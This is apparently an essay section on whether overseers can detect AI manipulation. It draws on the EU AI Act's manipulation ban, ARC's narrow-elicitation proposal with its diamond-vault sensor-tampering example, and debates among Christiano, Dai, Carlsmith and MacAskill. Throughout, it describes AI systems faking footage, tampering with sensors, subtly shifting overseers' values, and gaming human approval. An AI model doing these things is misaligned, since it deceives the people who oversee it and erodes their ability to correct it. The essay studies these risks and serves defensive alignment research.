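The combination also allows some interference with people that would count as tampering if done to a camera. Looping a camera's footage is tampering even while the diamond is still in the vault. But read literally, the ban doesn't apply when an AI deceives someone into a decision she would have made anyway.

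Someone also has to decide what "otherwise" means. Without the AI, Ruth would still be an unbeliever and wouldn't be paying the church. But if the AI had left out only the false story about the healing, she might well have converted anyway because of the argument and the people at church. Since the law ties the decision to a particular technique, it seems more natural to imagine the same eight months without that technique than without the AI.

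Each condition calls for different evidence. Comparing records of what the system told people with the facts can prove deception. Internal documents and instructions can show the objective, as the researchers' prompts would in the conspiracy experiments. Experiments like Wen and colleagues' could show an impaired ability to decide by measuring whether people make more errors after an AI has argued with them, but this works only for questions with known answers. A user's own impression is weak evidence because people are poor at recognising false claims.

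A regulator could show what people would otherwise have decided by comparing groups that a company had randomly assigned to versions of its product with and without the technique. Even a good experiment would leave individual cases uncertain. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, 16.5 points more than after talking to a human persuader. If the AI would have converted everyone whom a human would have converted, then about a third of its converts (16.5 out of 48) would not have changed sides for a human, but the figures don't show which ones. That share would presumably be larger if the alternative were no persuasion. Because the ban also covers groups, a regulator might be able to prove that a technique distorted the behaviour of many users without proving it for any one of them.

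Influence can be unlawful even when the person knows about it. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban describe subliminal techniques as inherently covert and able to bypass a person's rational defences, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But the Act's explanatory text extends the ban to cases where people know about such a technique and can't resist it. The law is therefore broader here than definitions of manipulation as hidden influence.

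The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission expects a case-by-case assessment, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the ban means.

The conditions best fit a single decision traceable to a single technique. The overseer who came to think of hospitals in terms of cost per patient, after a year of conversations with an AI, may never have read a false sentence, and perhaps none of her decisions stands out as distorted. A long randomised trial could show that such conversations change how people judge hospitals. But a court could find that they had impaired her ability to make an informed decision only if it first held that a good decision about a hospital includes considering what a town owes its residents.

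## Can oversight work without deciding what the untampered human would say?

Developers might be able to put off deciding what a good judgment about the hospital includes. They could ask an AI only whether the residents are alive, have enough to eat, and are still themselves. This is how ARC hopes to manage without a baseline. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that unambiguous questions like these, the only kind narrow elicitation allows, would be enough to use powerful AI safely, with the AI looking after people until they have worked out what they want. All this assumes that someone finds a way to get honest answers to these questions.

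### Guarding people like the diamond

The approach is attractive because it turns much of the problem back into one about physical facts. An overseer's approval of a hospital closure has no agreed ground truth, but whether she is alive, whether she slept last night, and whether somebody has put machines in her neurons are matters of fact. If an AI answers such questions honestly, a plan that fakes footage of happy people has no advantage in a search through the AI's possible plans.

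Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI doesn't need to get borderline cases right. If the world is going well, nobody has to wonder whether the people in it are alive and healthy. Once it is unclear whether something still counts as a living person, things have already gone wrong, and the AI should have steered away earlier. This is convincing for life and health, but less convincing for happiness, which they put on the same list. Ruth may be alive, well fed and plainly cheerful after her conversion, and people will still disagree about whether those eight months went well.

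Another proposal is to keep ambiguity out of training by generating an alternative to each of the reporter's answers and penalising the original only if it is clearly worse. An honest reporter is then not penalised for answers that people would merely have worded differently, so a human simulator gains less by copying people's quirks.

### Where "unambiguous" ends

Even "still themselves" needs care. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects. Someone asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because being the same chair is her explanation of why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05. Now suppose somebody replaced the chair between those two times with a carefully chosen copy, perhaps one tiny piece at a time. It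 may be debatable whether the result is the same chair, but a question about its history can still have a clear answer. It is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it.

They apply this to a strawberry that an AI has made from scratch on a plate. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so the AI needn't settle whether this is one. The AI's owner can instead ask where it came from. A normal strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant. Each step may raise a new doubt, since the AI could also have built a plant with the right DNA. But the chain eventually reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that one. If the strawberry has no such history, the AI mustn't claim that it does, even if the best explanation it can offer is that the atoms came together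 at random.

Christiano and colleagues hope to check human reflection in a similar way. They would trace next year's overseer back, day by day, to today's, and ask at each step whether she got there by ordinary living. Ordinary living is much harder to define for a mind than ordinary growth is for a strawberry. We know roughly how a plant grows from a seed, and assembly by an AI isn't part of it. But people talk an overseer into things on ordinary days, so if an AI talked her into closing the hospital, her history would look much the same as if a colleague had.

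Christiano and colleagues use miasma as an example of a faulty human concept. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame miasma, a kind of bad air. When ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers would like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that the overseers call miasma. If a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should deny that miasma was the cause. But the researchers wouldn't count a wrong answer here as a failure of their method, because the overseers' theory is too crude to make the question unambiguous. They regard working out the right answer as a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

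"Manipulation" may be a less precise word than "diamond". People use it for a familiar pattern in which someone flatters, isolates or wears down another person, who often regrets what she did as a result. Something real presumably explains the pattern, but philosophers disagree about whether it is bypassed reason, trickery, pressure or something else. An AI could correctly report manipulation in familiar cases, but when it influences people in ways no human could, the word may be too imprecise for there to be a correct answer about whether it manipulated them.

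### Sensors that people add later

A reader of ARC's proposal asked Christiano whether people could deal with sensor tampering by adding more sensors after the fact. The reader suggested that, as long as the AI didn't corrupt the people, they could keep adding sensors until the gap between fooling every sensor and being honest no longer mattered. Christiano replied that in some sense this was exactly what ARC wanted to do.

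Suppose the vault has one camera today, but the owner could put a scale under the pedestal next month and hire a gemmologist next year. If the AI's score depends on what the owner eventually concludes, a fake diamond has to pass all of these checks, and perhaps others using instruments that nobody has invented yet. With enough of these checks, guarding the real diamond becomes easier than faking it.

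But Christiano added that one still has to rule out some tampering first. There must really be happy people deciding what to do, under conditions they think will help them find the answer, not just camera footage of such people. An AI that has replaced the owner with a recording doesn't have to fool a gemmologist, because nobody will be there to hire one. So overseers need honest answers from the start to the narrow questions about whether the people are real.

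The reader had also assumed that the AI wouldn't corrupt anyone. If the AI persuades the owner to stop caring about the diamond, the owner won't hire a gemmologist either, even if they are alive and well fed.

### Influence that looks like noise

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A person looking at herself in 24 hours' time can tell that she has eaten and hasn't been shot, but not whether a clever conversation has moved her towards a view she wouldn't really endorse, or whether she has caught a virus that barely affects her behaviour now but will eventually transform her values.

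Narrow elicitation can't distinguish gradual influence on an overseer from noise. If she asks why a phrase appealed to her on Tuesday, the AI may answer "chance", just as it may when asked about Bob's random number. The AI would have to reveal that the happy people on camera are dead, even if the method that killed them was strange, but not that they are alive and slowly coming to want something else. An overseer who learned over a year to think of hospitals in terms of cost per patient would pass every daily check.

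The overseer could try a more ambitious kind of elicitation and ask the AI whether anything she would disapprove of is influencing her decision. If the AI planned the influence, it may well have the information she needs. However, Christiano and colleagues think the methods they explored probably couldn't handle this question. One likely reason is that a direct translator expresses what the AI knows in variables the human already uses. She has a variable for where the diamond is, but none for an influence that works in a way she can't conceive of. More training examples might not help, because people would have to label them and would label the most successful manipulation as harmless.

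The ambitious question also depends on a choice of baseline. Even a perfectly honest AI would need to know whether the overseer meant the objections she has now, those she would have after a full explanation, or those she would have after years of reflection.

Christiano and colleagues therefore fall back on averaging over the overseer's possible selves. They concede that if the problem can't be avoided, researchers may want to focus on methods that could scale to the ambitious version.

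It might still help the overseer to ask a less ambitious question, such as how she would have voted if the AI had shown her the families' accounts before the surgical records. The AI wouldn't need a definition of manipulation to answer, because the question is about her behaviour, but ARC is uncertain whether it could answer counterfactual questions at all. If she learned that she would have voted the other way, she would know that her vote depended on the order of the evidence, though not which vote was right. She could then look at the evidence again or ask other people to decide with her.

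### When the AI can't just ask

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), accepts much of the reasoning behind this approach. He thinks people have to take the next few steps well, but don't have to solve consciousness or metaethics before they build powerful AI, or even know what procedure would solve them. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that the worst things an AI might do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are bad. And when a well-behaved AI is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often ask people.

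But he treats manipulation as an exception. He finds it plausible that it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that we understand manipulation too poorly to prevent this. Highly capable AIs will be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than parents can with children or advertisers with customers, so existing human practice gives them little guidance. Asking people may not help, because there may be no time or the situation may be too complicated to explain, for instance if the AI interacts with a million bots through some elaborate data structure. People's answers may also depend on how the AI describes the case, and the AI can tell which description will lead them to approve and which will lead them to object.

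This last difficulty also affects the question about the order of the evidence. The AI has to choose a wording for its answer, and it may be able to predict which wording will make the overseer reconsider and which will reassure her.

Carlsmith concludes that AIs must be both able and disposed to extend the concept of manipulation to new cases in ways people would endorse on reflection. He expects the ability to come eventually with general progress and worries more about the disposition. This standard still depends on what people would say on reflection, but it is less demanding. The AI's concept doesn't have to match ours exactly, as long as it leads to acceptable behaviour in the cases that matter, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest enough to trust.

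How far narrow elicitation can go probably depends on what the AI does. The SmartVault's AI operates locks, so it can mostly avoid influencing what its owner thinks. An assistant that people consult all day can't, because every answer influences the person who asked, however it is worded. Carlsmith seems right to worry that such an assistant will face hard questions about influence today, even if everyone agrees to postpone those about value.

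### Thinking now and competing later, or the reverse

Narrow elicitation only gives people more time, so the plan also depends on their using it well. In 2021 Christiano suggested that they could do so by separating deliberation, in which people learn, argue and resolve their disagreements, from competition, in which they make money, run campaigns and fight wars. Competition pushes people towards whatever views help them win. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing until they had finished thinking, but they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, since either could give one of them an advantage. Christiano therefore suggests that each have an AI that earns money for them and keeps them safe while they think at their own pace. Once Alice and Bob knew what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs had gathered for them.

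Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either category. Alice needs Bob's experience and criticism to think well, but every conversation also gives him a chance to mislead her. They could think separately for a long time, but then they wouldn't learn from each other, and either might come back as an adversary. They could agree not to manipulate each other, but they would first have to agree on what counts as manipulation. Christiano has no clean solution and expects this part to be messy.

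One reader also pointed out that Alice's AI has to know what she intends in order to compete on her behalf. If the situation is strange enough, she may not know herself, and finding out would take the deliberation she had put off. For example, her AI might manage the hospital while she considers what a town owes its residents. If a rival offers to buy the site, the AI has to respond before she has finished.

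Wei Dai asked whether people would deliberate well without competition. He argued that our present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest and raise living standards. Without such pressure, these standards might drift like clothing fashions, since people also use their beliefs to signal who they are. He also doubted that the way people deliberate would stay the same in the meantime. It is unclear how many people would choose to shield their thinking from new technology, and he feared that people might never recover from the drift that cable news and social media had already caused.

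Christiano agreed that competition is a useful check, because communities that reason badly tend to lose influence to others, but he saw little evidence that societies slide back permanently. Dai thought bad deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost through failures the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. These guesses reflect a disagreement about whether people usually "snap out of" bad ideas. Dai asked what mechanism would make them do so. Past recoveries are some evidence that one exists, though they happened when no propagandist could tailor every sentence to every listener.

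Even if people suspended their moral arguments and resumed them later, they would have to trust each other again. Another reader worried that small groups with high internal trust might keep deliberating but be unable to share their insights, because outsiders would suspect manipulation. Christiano suggested that people could show each other details of their histories, or join new communities whose members have histories that others trust. As with the strawberry, a history could show that nobody had rewired a person's brain, but it would be less useful for showing whether the arguments that changed her mind were good.

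### How long is later?

Christiano had imagined ordinary humans deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but acknowledged that this might be unrealistic. Dai has since argued that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades, so he favours a long pause in AI development. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that much shorter delays are worth pursuing. He thinks extending the most rapid period of AI progress from six months to a year would be at least as valuable as extending it from one decade to two, and far easier to achieve.

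Dai answered that several problems may all need solutions before the future can go really well. He illustrated this with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1 + x/10}}.$$

Suppose $f(x)$ is the probability of solving one problem with a pause of $x$ years. If there are four such independent problems, the probability of solving them all is $f(x)^4$.

| Length of pause | One problem solved | All four solved |
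|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds only half as much as the first for a single problem, but slightly more for all four together. The formula is only an illustration, and the effect would be weaker if progress on one problem helped with the others, as progress in metaphilosophy might well do.

MacAskill also wants to use AIs to work on these problems. Dai objects that human judgment is currently the only way to assess progress on them, and an AI may find it easier to exploit that judgment than to make real progress. An AI that writes philosophy to win approval has the same incentive as one that sends the owner pictures of a diamond.

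People may also never return to the questions they have postponed. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while a legible problem appears unsolved, but they may well allow it if the remaining problems are obscure. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems can be harmful, because it brings powerful AI closer. A slow change in what people value is harder to explain to a company's leaders than faked camera footage. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI among the problems that may still need explaining to them.

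On this argument, success with narrow elicitation could remove a reason for caution while people remained open to subtle influence. Sensor tampering is still worth solving, since people whom an AI has replaced with a recording can't deliberate at all. But developers who solved it would have to be clear about which kinds of influence their AI still wouldn't report.

An essay published by the research organisation Forethought in June 2026 argues for handing high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities in response. It claims that AIs are likely to be more virtuous and much smarter than people, and better at making difficult decisions quickly. Matthew Adelstein, who also favours a handoff, told Forethought that he leans towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good instead of what humans would want on reflection, although he expects the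 two to converge.

If there is an objective good and AIs can find it, we need the overseer's untampered judgment only as evidence, if at all. But someone still has to decide when an AI is good enough at moral philosophy to take over. Adelstein and his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether people could recognise philosophy better than their own, and whether training AIs with different standards of reasoning and looking for convergence would help. Agreement between two cameras is good evidence because we know both point at the same pedestal. But if two AIs agreed about the hospital, they might both have found the moral truth, or both have learned what their human trainers find persuasive.
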